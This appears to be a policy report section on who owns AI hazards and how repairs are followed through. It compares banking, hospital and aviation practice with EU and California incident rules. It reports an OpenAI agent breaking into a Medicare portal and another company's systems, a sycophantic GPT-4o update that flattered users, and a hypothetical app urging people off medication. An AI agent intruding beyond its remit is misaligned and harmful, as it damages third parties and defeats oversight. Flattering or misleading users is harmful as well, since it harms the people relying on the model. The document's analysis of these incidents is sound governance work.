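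The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, describes how the regime works in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Senior managers hold defined functions, such as running the firm's finances or its technology. The firm must also assign someone to each responsibility listed in the rules, such as outsourcing and whistleblowing. Every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and a map of the whole firm shows how they fit together. Managers need a regulator's approval before they start, and must take reasonable steps to control the business they are responsible for. If a post suddenly falls vacant, an unapproved stand-in can normally cover it for no more than 12 weeks.

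Most of these responsibilities cover a whole area of the business, but supervisors have pushed the regime closer to individual risks. After meetings with a bank, the PRA increasingly writes to ask which senior manager is responsible for dealing with the key risks it has identified. Once the bank answers, the PRA can ask about those risks again the next year. An owner named in a company's private hazard log may never face that kind of follow-up.

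#### What the regulator found

Of those who responded to the evaluation's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. Some firms reported better handovers between senior staff, which is encouraging because hazards often lose their owners.

The PRA acknowledged that a regulator should be cautious about its own survey of the firms it regulates. A sample of about 120 firms is enough for a rough percentage if it is balanced, although Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that it covered less than a tenth of the firms the PRA regulates. The banks' incentives are a bigger problem than the sample size, because a bank has little to gain by telling its regulator that a major reform achieved nothing. The survey also asked about behaviour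 in general, so it can't show whether banks fixed known risks any sooner.

Bank employees have less reason to please the regulator. In a separate survey by the Banking Standards Board, the share of employees who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is probably the best evidence in the regime's favour. But the survey had no comparison group and covered a growing range of employees, so part of the rise could come from changes in who answered.

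Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut a responsible person's bonus or other variable pay. These cuts could have been a more objective measure of the regime's effect, but rules linking pay to risk were older than the regime, and the PRA couldn't show that the regime had added anything to them.

#### Few penalties and a lighter regime

Regulators have rarely punished anyone. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals by 2020, and its completed cases mostly concerned breaches of older standards. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had opened 71 investigations into senior managers by March 2022 and closed 24 (FCA, 2022). Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* gives a separate count of one enforcement action from 64 investigations, more than half of them still open. The FCA points out that about 48,000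 of the firms covered joined only in December 2019, which left little time for cases against their managers.

The small number of penalties is hard to interpret. The threat of a penalty may have made managers more careful, or regulators may struggle to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. Penalties are also a poor measure of follow-through, because a bank that fixed every known risk on time would never incur one. More penalties might not help, since fear of becoming a scapegoat can stop people from reporting hazards.

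The government and both regulators now aim to halve the regime's burden, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). The government plans to remove from the statute the requirement that firms certify less senior staff every year, and to let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval. Firms with many certified staff had complained about carrying out thousands of assessments, and several respondents thought the certificate had become a formality. Most of the first rule changes took effect on 24 April, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HFW, reports that the changes needing an act of Parliament are now in draft legislation.

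These reforms are partly meant to help the economy grow, so they aren't a neutral judgement of what worked. Still, the government wants to keep individual accountability at the top while removing much of the paperwork below it. Some respondents warned against cutting the number of senior roles too far, because key risks might then have no clear owner. An AI developer could similarly put most of its effort into owners for its more serious hazards and not require an annual form from everyone else.

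### Does the owner know the work?

Ownership means something different in studies of software. Researchers treat the developer who has made the largest share of the changes to a piece of code as its owner, though nobody appointed that developer to the role.

*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) found that code ownership in Windows Vista and Windows 7 was related to faults before release and failures afterwards. Components tended to have more problems if many inexperienced contributors had worked on them, or if the top developer had made only a small share of the changes.

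Suppose one engineer has made 80% of the changes to a misuse filter, while twelve engineers have each made a small share of the changes to another. The Windows results suggest that the first filter will have fewer faults. But a company can't get the same benefit by naming one of the twelve as owner in the log, because that engineer still knows only a small part of the code. The faults may also be the cause of having many contributors rather than the result, because a component that keeps failing will attract people from other teams to repair it.

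The strength of the relationship also varies between projects. In *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010) compared Vista with two open-source projects, the Firefox web browser and the programming tool Eclipse. They found a relationship in all three, but its strength depended on how the project was developed. Researchers who repeated the analysis on other open-source software have since doubted that the relationship holds in general.

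The choice of owner matters in a hazard log, because someone who already understands the filter will probably notice more than someone more senior. A head of product who owns the hazard therefore needs an action owner who knows the code well.

### What happens to safety actions in hospitals

Hospital safety work is the closest match to a hazard log. When something goes wrong, investigators find out why and recommend changes, and a manager then has to carry them out.

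Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014), in *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, asked managers at a Swedish university hospital what had become of 254 recommendations. The managers had at least started to act on 45% of them and hadn't acted on 33%. Nobody could say what had happened to the remaining 22%. The hospital had no proper system for recording what had been done, so the figures depend heavily on people's memories.

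Each of these investigations had a manager in charge of following it up, either the chief medical officer, who worked across departments, or the head of a clinical department, who was closer to the problem. Action followed in 43% of cases under the chief medical officer and 46% under department heads. Which manager was responsible made little difference, and having one clearly wasn't enough under either arrangement, just as having a senior official in charge of airworthiness wasn't enough for the Nimrod.

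Wrigstad and colleagues conclude that hospitals are better at making changes "close in space", meaning close to the manager who receives the recommendation. Their data support this only weakly. Managers acted on 47% of the recommendations that a department could carry out itself and 42% of those that needed help from elsewhere in the hospital. Only one of the seven recommendations that involved outside organisations led to action, but seven is too few to show much.

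The effect of staff turnover is much clearer. One chief medical officer had been involved in 29 of the investigations, and the successor had looked at only three of them before the researchers asked. New department heads had looked at six of 41. Responsibility formally passed to each new holder of the post, but the new holders mostly didn't know which investigations they had taken over. One admitted they had never heard of any of them.

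A hazard log that lists the post, its holder and the starting date would show when the owner changed, but it wouldn't inform the new owner. The handover should include the list of open hazards, and the new owner should have to confirm each serious one. *Experience feedback committees* (François, Lecoanet and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar problem at a French hospital, where five of the 20 safety committees had stopped working for between six and 26 months because of staffing problems, such as the resignation of the committee's leader.

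#### Do owners and deadlines predict completion?

The hospital studies mostly don't report whether naming an owner improves follow-through, which would be the most useful thing to learn from them. The French committees decided on 206 corrective actions in a year, naming a person for 77% of them and setting a deadline for 26%. François and colleagues don't report how many were completed. They found that busier committees named more people and set more deadlines, but they compared counts rather than shares of actions. A committee with ten actions can name more people than a committee with two, even if it is no more careful.

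Reviews of maternal deaths show the same gap. *Systematic exploration of local reviews of the care of maternal deaths* examined 140 reviews by hospitals and other local services in the UK and Ireland. While 88% of them listed actions, only 55% included a timeline and a responsible person, and only 14% included an audit. *Maternal death surveillance and response in Tanzania* checked 285 planned actions and found that 93% had a time limit, but it couldn't establish how many had been carried out because the health facilities had no written evidence.

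*Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on hospital investigations, found that many studies don't report what effect the recommendations had. Hospitals have investigated incidents for decades, yet nobody can use their records to determine whether naming an owner helps. AI developers are starting their hazard logs now and could avoid this problem by recording a few more dates.

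### Warnings, checks and rewards

The US veterans' health system has come closer to testing measures that can accompany naming an owner. In April 2018 it told its medical centres to review the case of every patient at very high risk of harm from opioid painkillers. At 136 of the 140 centres, a designated contact was responsible for the reviews. The health system also randomly chose half of the centres to receive a stricter notice. Those centres would have to write an action plan and accept outside help if they hadn't reviewed 97% of these patients after six months.

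The stricter notice made no detectable difference. *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout* (Rogal, Chinman and colleagues, 2020) analysed 89 centres, which had typically reviewed 71% of their high-risk patients. A quarter of the centres had reviewed less than half, even though nearly every centre had a designated contact and all had clear instructions.

The researchers counted reviews between July and September, before the six months were over. During the count, the centres with the stricter notice had been warned about extra oversight but hadn't yet experienced any, so the results don't show that checking is useless. Because almost every centre had a named contact, the trial also can't show what the contacts contributed.

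Centres whose contacts reported monitoring progress and adjusting their approach had completion rates about 40% higher than the rest, after allowing for some other differences. Those that reported regularly sharing lessons had rates about 32% higher. These results seem plausible, but Rogal and colleagues tested 68 strategies, and four looked successful in their main analysis. Three or four would probably look successful by chance at the usual 5% significance level, even if none of them worked.

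Rewards seemed to work better in the same health system. In 2008 it introduced an award for hospitals that investigated incidents well and on time, then carried out and evaluated the resulting actions. The award brought recognition but no money. *Improving RCA performance* (Bagian, King and colleagues, 2011) reports that the share of investigations finished within 45 days rose from 52% to 94%, and the share of action plans with stronger measures and outcomes from 34% to 70%.

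These improvements are large, but no comparison group went without the award, so other changes might explain part of the rise. Three of the four authors worked for the centre that sponsored it. A hospital can also finish an investigation on time without fixing the problems it found, so hospitals that wanted the award might have improved their reports more than conditions on their wards. Even so, the results suggest that a company can get people to act faster by paying attention to how quickly they act, perhaps more than by changing who is responsible.

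*Creating a Defined Process to Improve the Timeliness* describes a hospital where investigations took too long, partly because its leaders had unclear roles and didn't treat the work as urgent. The hospital gave every investigation an action plan owner and an executive sponsor, who makes sure that meetings happen and frees people to attend them. The pairing is sensible because the sponsor can supply the authority and time that an owner often lacks. But because the hospital introduced both roles together, no one could tell from the result how much came from naming the owner.

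The worked entry for the Hausa gap has the same problem. It names Joan Pritchard as the owner, but it also sets a deadline, an automatic restriction and a test by outsiders. If the filter reached 95% on time, Pritchard might deserve the credit, or the engineers might have worked late because they knew the app would otherwise stop answering in Hausa. The company needn't care which if it has only one hazard, but with 500 it would want to know whether it could skip the weekly meetings with owners and keep only the automatic restrictions.

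### How to measure follow-through

A developer could measure follow-through in three ways:

- **Share closed on time:** of all the hazards due in a given quarter, the percentage that the company closed by their original deadline.
- **Time to closure:** the median number of days between opening an entry and accepting the evidence that closes it.
- **Recurrence:** of the hazards closed in a given period, the percentage that came back within a set time, such as six months.

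The first measure uses the original deadline because a company could otherwise count every hazard as closed on time by extending each deadline it was about to miss. The count should also include hazards that are still open, because leaving them out would exclude the worst ones.

Average time to closure can also mislead if it leaves out hazards that are still open. Suppose a team closed four of its ten hazards after 10 days each, and the other six are still open after 100 days. The average for the closed hazards is 10 days, but the median for all ten is more than 100 days, since over half have already lasted that long. A developer should use standard statistical methods that account for cases that haven't finished yet.

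Recurrence is the hardest to measure because someone has to check for it. If nobody retests the filter in Hausa after the next model update, the recorded recurrence will be zero even if the filter has failed again. The company should repeat the test it used to close the hazard, both on a fixed schedule and after any change that might bring the hazard back.

The three measures are best used together, because people can improve any one of them without making anything safer. Generous deadlines raise the share closed on time, but they tend to lengthen the time to closure. Careless repairs shorten the time to closure but should show up as recurrences. Hazards that the company accepts instead of fixing should go in a separate column, because otherwise accepting a hazard will become the quickest way to close an entry.

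A single overall percentage can still mislead if it mixes trivial and serious hazards. A team that closes 50 spelling mistakes in warning messages and ignores one route to malicious software would have closed 98% of its hazards. The developer should report each risk level separately, even though this leaves fewer hazards in each group.

### How many hazards would a test need?

Suppose a developer closes 60% of its hazards on time and hopes naming owners would raise this to 75%. It could name an owner for a random half of its new hazards and record the other half under "Safeguards team", with the same deadlines and checks for both. Any difference in on-time closure between the halves would then be due to either naming an owner or chance.

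To limit the role of chance, researchers usually make two choices. They accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, and they want an 80% probability (called power) of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of hazards needed in each group is then approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)²

The first bracket combines the two choices, 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% power. The second measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the size of the improvement. This comes to 7.84 × 0.4275 ÷ 0.0225, or about 149. So the developer needs about 150 hazards in each group, or 300 altogether.

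The answer depends heavily on how large an improvement the developer expects:

| On-time closure rises from 60% to | Hazards needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 1,470 |
| 70% | about 350 |
| 75% | about 150 |
| 80% | about 80 |

A smaller test would usually miss the benefit even if naming owners helped. With 30 hazards in each group, the developer would have only about a 24% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75%, and might drop a useful practice after finding no effect.

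Even 150 may be too few, because the formula assumes that hazards are independent, and hazards within one team share a manager, engineers and workload. Randomly assigning individual hazards can also make the benefit of ownership look larger than it is. If an engineer has two open hazards and only one has a named owner who keeps asking about it, the engineer will probably work on that one first, and the other will take longer than it would have otherwise.

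Assigning whole teams at random avoids most of this but requires more hazards. If each team has ten hazards, and hazards in the same team are slightly correlated (0.05), the number needed rises by 45%, to about 220 in each group. That means 22 teams with named owners and 22 without, which is a lot for one company.

If the developer can assign hazards individually, it could learn more from the same 300 by testing two things at once. It would divide them into four groups: a named owner, a weekly check by someone outside the team, both, or neither. Comparing all the hazards that have an owner with all those that don't shows the effect of naming one, and the same approach works for the checks. This is reasonable as long as the effect of each doesn't depend much on the other. The banking regime gives some reason to suspect that naming an owner works only when somebody checks. To test that, the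 developer would need about four times as many hazards to detect a difference of the same size.

Hazards that could kill people should be left out of this experiment because they should have a named owner from the first day. The results might therefore not apply to the worst hazards. Few developers will have enough less serious hazards to get an answer quickly, but several could run the same trial and combine their results. Each would need to share only the number of hazards in each group and how many were closed on time, without describing any weaknesses in its models.

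## What happens to hazards found after release?

Many people handle a hazard found after release before anyone removes it, and current rules cover only some of the handovers between them. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but neither requires a company to name the person who must fix the cause. A developer can therefore file every report on time and still leave the hazard in place.

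Suppose that three weeks after the chat app's public release, a pharmacist writes to customer support to report that two pharmacy customers have stopped taking their blood pressure tablets, and that both mentioned the app had encouraged them to stop. This is how the company would first hear of the medication hazard described earlier. The hazard log has no entry for it because nobody tested for it. Stelling and colleagues found that most published frameworks have no process for spotting risks outside a fixed list.

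### From a complaint to an owner

The first person to read the pharmacist's message will probably be a support agent with eighty other messages to answer. The agent apologises for a wrong answer and closes the ticket, and nobody who works on safety sees the message. The head of customer support could own this step and require agents to forward any message mentioning physical harm to the safety team the same day.

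The EU's code gives companies other ways to hear about problems. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists methods of monitoring after release, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults) and watching public forums. To find serious incidents, signatories must also review sources such as police reports, news stories and social media. They usually have to give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company normally can't delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. That limit could help establish who owns a hazard, because managers will want to know who is dealing with it if it is about to become public.

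A developer can miss incidents even on its own computers. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the Hugging Face investigation, who say OpenAI didn't notice its agent's break-in until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the report describes a real hazard and how serious it is. A safety engineer on a weekly rota could own this. A problem affecting two customers at one pharmacy looks minor, and it can get lost if this week's engineer sees the pharmacist's message and next week's sees a similar one from a patient's daughter. The engineer should search for similar conversations before grading the hazard. If the problem occurs in one in 2,000 long conversations, and the app has a million of those a day, it happens about 500 times a day.

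A hazard found after release needs an owner. Leaving it in a queue marked "unassigned" brings back the problem of many hands, so it would help to make the head of product the default owner of every new hazard in the app until another manager accepts it in writing. The head of product will be a poor match for some hazards but will have a good reason to find the right person quickly.

A hazard report can also go to someone who has left the organization. Suppose reports about medical advice go automatically to a health specialist who left a month before the launch. Nobody reads the mailbox, but the log shows an owner and a date, so the entry attracts less attention than an unassigned one. When an owner leaves, their manager should take over their open entries until a successor confirms them. If nobody acknowledges a new report within a day, the system should treat it as unassigned again, even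 if it has a named owner.

### Restricting the model and reopening the safety case

The owner's first job is to limit the harm, usually before anybody knows the cause. Joan Pritchard, the head of product in the worked log entry, might have the app decline questions about stopping a prescription and refer people to a pharmacist. Someone on duty at weekends also needs the authority to impose such restrictions. A model update months later can remove a restriction by accident if it comes with new instructions and nobody remembers why the old ones included it. The log entry should therefore list the restriction as a safeguard that engineers retest after every update.

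Someone also has to check whether the original argument for release still holds. Under Measure 7.2 of the EU's code, a company must give the AI Office a detailed justification for treating a model's systemic risks as acceptable, along with the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. One condition for the chat app might be that the misuse filter stops fewer than 95 of 100 dangerous requests in any supported language. A company can easily assign someone to monitor a condition like this, because it involves a single measurement, but Measure 7.2 doesn't require it to do so. The listed conditions also may not cover the medication hazard, which nobody foresaw.

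Measure 7.6 also requires a company to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". Examples include a condition from Measure 7.2 coming true, a material change to the model or its use, new findings that cast doubt on the original tests, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model "or a similar model". A developer could therefore have to reopen its safety case because of a competitor's accident, which is sensible when several companies train their models in similar ways.

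The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for this kind of update, with no fixed deadline. But if a company makes a deliberate change that undermines the justification, it must finish the new assessment before users get the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, a model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. These rules cover only systemic risks, and a company might decide that bad advice about tablets isn't one.

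The executive who monitors risk is a better choice than Pritchard to decide whether to reopen the safety case. That executive may have trouble finding staff to do the work, since the people who wrote the safety case will probably be busy writing one for the next model.

If the risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again before going ahead. The release committee should make this decision, as it did before the launch. But delay now has the opposite effect. Before a launch, a committee that never gets round to meeting keeps the model off the market, and afterwards it keeps the model on. One remedy would be for the approval to lapse 14 days after a serious new hazard enters the log, unless the committee renews it. (This works only for private weights, since a developer can't withdraw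 public ones.)

### Who has to be told, and how soon?

Measure 9.3 sets the Code's deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. They depend on the harm that the model directly or indirectly led to:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
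| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report harm once it reasonably suspects that its model caused it. But the reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement, not from the incident. A developer that rarely checks its old logs could therefore report a break-in months after it happened and still meet the five-day deadline.

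The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. The regular updates are probably the best part of the Code for follow-through, since someone has to find out what has happened at the company since the last one. But the Code doesn't require the company to name the person making the repair.

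The Code makes managing the response to serious incidents part of risk ownership. Under its model arrangement, the head of product would lead the response. This works well for the first few hours, when the company may need to switch something off. But the root cause analysis might lead back to the head of product's own decision to launch, so the executive who monitors risk could be a better choice to write it.

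California's rules are simpler. Under the incident section of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the state's reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, so the state might never find out whether anyone fixed the cause.

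The category is also narrow. According to the National Law Review, it covers unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls. If one of the pharmacist's customers died, the Code's ten-day deadline would probably apply as soon as the company suspected a link, but California's probably wouldn't, because the model was giving bad advice in an ordinary conversation and nobody had lost control of it.

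In California, developers can't learn much from each other's reports because the reports are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor will receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the office must produce an annual summary without company names. Singer and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the design choices California still has to make.

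Under both sets of rules, incident reports go to government offices. Neither Measure 9.3 nor California's incident section requires a developer to tell the people it has harmed, or the organisation whose computers its agent broke into. A company's legal team would naturally own the reports to regulators, but someone else should own contacting the victims. If the lawyers conclude that an incident isn't reportable, colleagues may also assume that it wasn't serious and stop working on the hazard that caused it.

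### Who finishes the job at OpenAI?

A hazard can remain long after the incident it caused has ended. The medication incident is over once the app declines questions about prescriptions, but the model still tends to encourage people, and this might reappear in a conversation about insulin. An outside reviewer should be responsible for closing the entry, and should close it only on evidence that the hazard itself is gone. Under the Code, the company largely decides when an incident counts as resolved.

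The incidents section of OpenAI's May 2026 framework summarises an internal document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The plan's early steps are fairly thorough. OpenAI may detect an incident through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. The plan contains procedures for grading an incident's severity and notifying the right teams. Response teams then investigate the cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident if necessary.

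The later steps are vaguer. Once the investigation is complete, OpenAI "takes steps to implement longer-term solutions", but the framework doesn't specify who takes them or by when. The company "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record what it learned and "address open action items". The incident section doesn't mention open actions anywhere else, so if OpenAI decides that it doesn't need a retrospective, nothing in the published procedure makes anyone responsible for unfinished repairs.

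OpenAI's internal plan may well assign an owner to every action. OpenAI could have published that rule without employees' names, which would be odd to include in a document for regulators. For example, it could have stated that every open action has an owner and a due date, and that a retrospective is compulsory after any serious incident. Because OpenAI left out the rule, California can't enforce it.

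The framework is also slightly looser than the Code on updating the safety justification. The Code requires an updated report on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions, while OpenAI promises only to "determine whether to update" its report every six months. The exceptions are nearly the same, but the Code's requires that a model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed, while OpenAI's requires only that its capabilities haven't "materially" changed. If a model became more flattering but not more capable, OpenAI's exception might apply when the Code's didn't.

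### The flattering update: five days

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that expert testers try each new model before launch, and that some of them thought this one "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. The formal tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the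 model liked it. OpenAI decided to launch, and later called this "the wrong call".

The cause seems to have been a combination of changes that each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This matches the kind of accident Leveson describes, in which each part passes its own test but the parts fail in combination.

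OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This hazard was easier to detect and reverse than most. Users could see the problem in their own conversations, and OpenAI was watching their reactions closely because the update was new. OpenAI also ran the model itself and still had the previous version, so it could remove the update before it fully understood the cause.

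The hazard got lost before release, when testers felt uneasy about the model and the company had no formal place to record their unease. Suppose a tester could have logged "the model's manner seems wrong; cause unknown", and the head of product had been required to answer before launch. The answer might still have been that users liked the model. But someone would have had to write it down, and might have asked the researchers who studied emotional reliance. Testers will often have vague doubts, and a company that investigated all of them for weeks would release very little. A day's conversation between the tester and the right researcher seems reasonable, though.

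OpenAI's changes to its launch review address part of this. It had used most of its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, not to block launches. It committed to blocking launches over these behaviours, and over problems with reliability or personality, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and user trials look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

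This is an improvement, because a tester's doubt can now stop a launch. But the announcement uses "we" throughout and doesn't name who weighs that doubt against good metrics. OpenAI got that decision wrong in April, and the person making it will still be under pressure to release.

### The Medicare portal: almost three months

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. So the hazard appeared after the company had started using the model, though not after a public release. OpenAI later wrote that it found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records or personal information.

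Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The last date in this table comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
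| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |
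| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

Apparently nobody knew about the breach for up to 54 days. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack in July had prompted the company to look back through its records. OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least 29 days before the Australian government did.

The second delay is harder to excuse because there were two hazards with different owners. OpenAI could restrict its agents, but only Services Australia could repair the portal, and it did not know about the weakness during those 29 days. Anyone else who discovered the weakness in that time could have used it.

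According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The order of steps in its May framework may have encouraged the mistake, since reporting comes last and draws on information from the investigation and the repair. That order suits reports to a regulator, but an organisation with an unfixed vulnerability needs to be told on the first day, even if many details turn out to be wrong. The framework does have OpenAI consider whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", so someone should have been considering early notice in August.

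OpenAI eventually sent the news to a public inbox for security tips. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. British defence projects can lose track of a hazard in the same way. Under the European railway rule, the hazard would have stayed open until Services Australia accepted it, which would have given someone at OpenAI a reason to phone on the first morning.

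Services Australia was also slow, even with a named official in charge. Its head of cybersecurity, Garrett McDonald, first warned other technology executives on 14 September, after a weekend had passed, and the agency waited another eight days before contacting OpenAI. It did, however, have staff whose job included reading the inbox.

Existing deadlines might not have helped much. If the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches had applied, a first report would have been due by about 17 August, more than three weeks before the email. But that report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. California's rule probably didn't apply, because nobody was hurt. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, although the government plans to introduce one in 2027.

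*OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. In late September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company has introduced new measures to prevent a repeat. A useful measure would be to make one person responsible for telling an affected organisation within a day, with a deputy for when that person is away.

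### Could models have airworthiness directives?

Aviation has a stronger way of dealing with hazards found after a product is in use. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or part and expects it in others of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. The directive describes the hazard, lists the affected products and sets out what must be done and by when, such as inspecting a bracket within 50 flying hours and replacing it if it has cracked. Compliance is compulsory, and each flight in an aircraft that doesn't comply is a separate violation.

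The duty to comply with an airworthiness directive falls on whoever owns or operates the aircraft at the time. A seller passes the aircraft's compliance records to the buyer, so the repair doesn't depend on one engineer's memory or one airline's survival. A hazard log could handle the departure of a risk owner in the same way, by attaching each open action to the model so that nobody could approve an update without seeing what was unfinished.

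An equivalent for AI would need an authority that can order a repair. The European Commission comes closest, since it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. The incident section of California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports and allows it to pass them on, but gives it no power to order a fix. The authority would also need engineers who understand the models well enough to write sensible instructions, though a developer's own staff will nearly always know more.

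It would also have to know who was running which model. This is easier with private weights than in aviation, because one order to the developer could cover every user, whereas an airline may have to take hundreds of aircraft out of service one by one. Companies that have built apps on the model would still need a warning, since a sudden change could break a tool that a hospital relies on. There is no register of who holds public weights, so a directive about them would amount to advice.

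The instruction would be the hardest part to write. A mechanic can replace a bracket and sign for it, but nobody can do that with the part of a model that encourages people to stop taking their tablets. A directive would instead have to specify a result, for example that the behaviour appears in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations on a test that the regulator chooses. Developers would have to repeat the test after each update, because it could undo the repair.

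Directives are also public, so when one operator runs into a hazard, airlines everywhere learn about it. For AI, publishing the details of a weakness could help attackers before anyone had fixed it. The authority could warn other developers privately first and publish once they had fixed their own models. This would be much better than California's confidential reports, which a rival developer with the same hazard may never see.

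A compulsory order can still require the wrong fix. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive within ten days. It required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for pilots to follow if a faulty sensor reading caused the aircraft to push its nose down. The 737 MAX stayed in service, and in March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA had acted quickly and made airlines responsible for carrying out the interim measure, but the measure relied on pilots to cope with the fault within moments, when the aircraft needed a software change.
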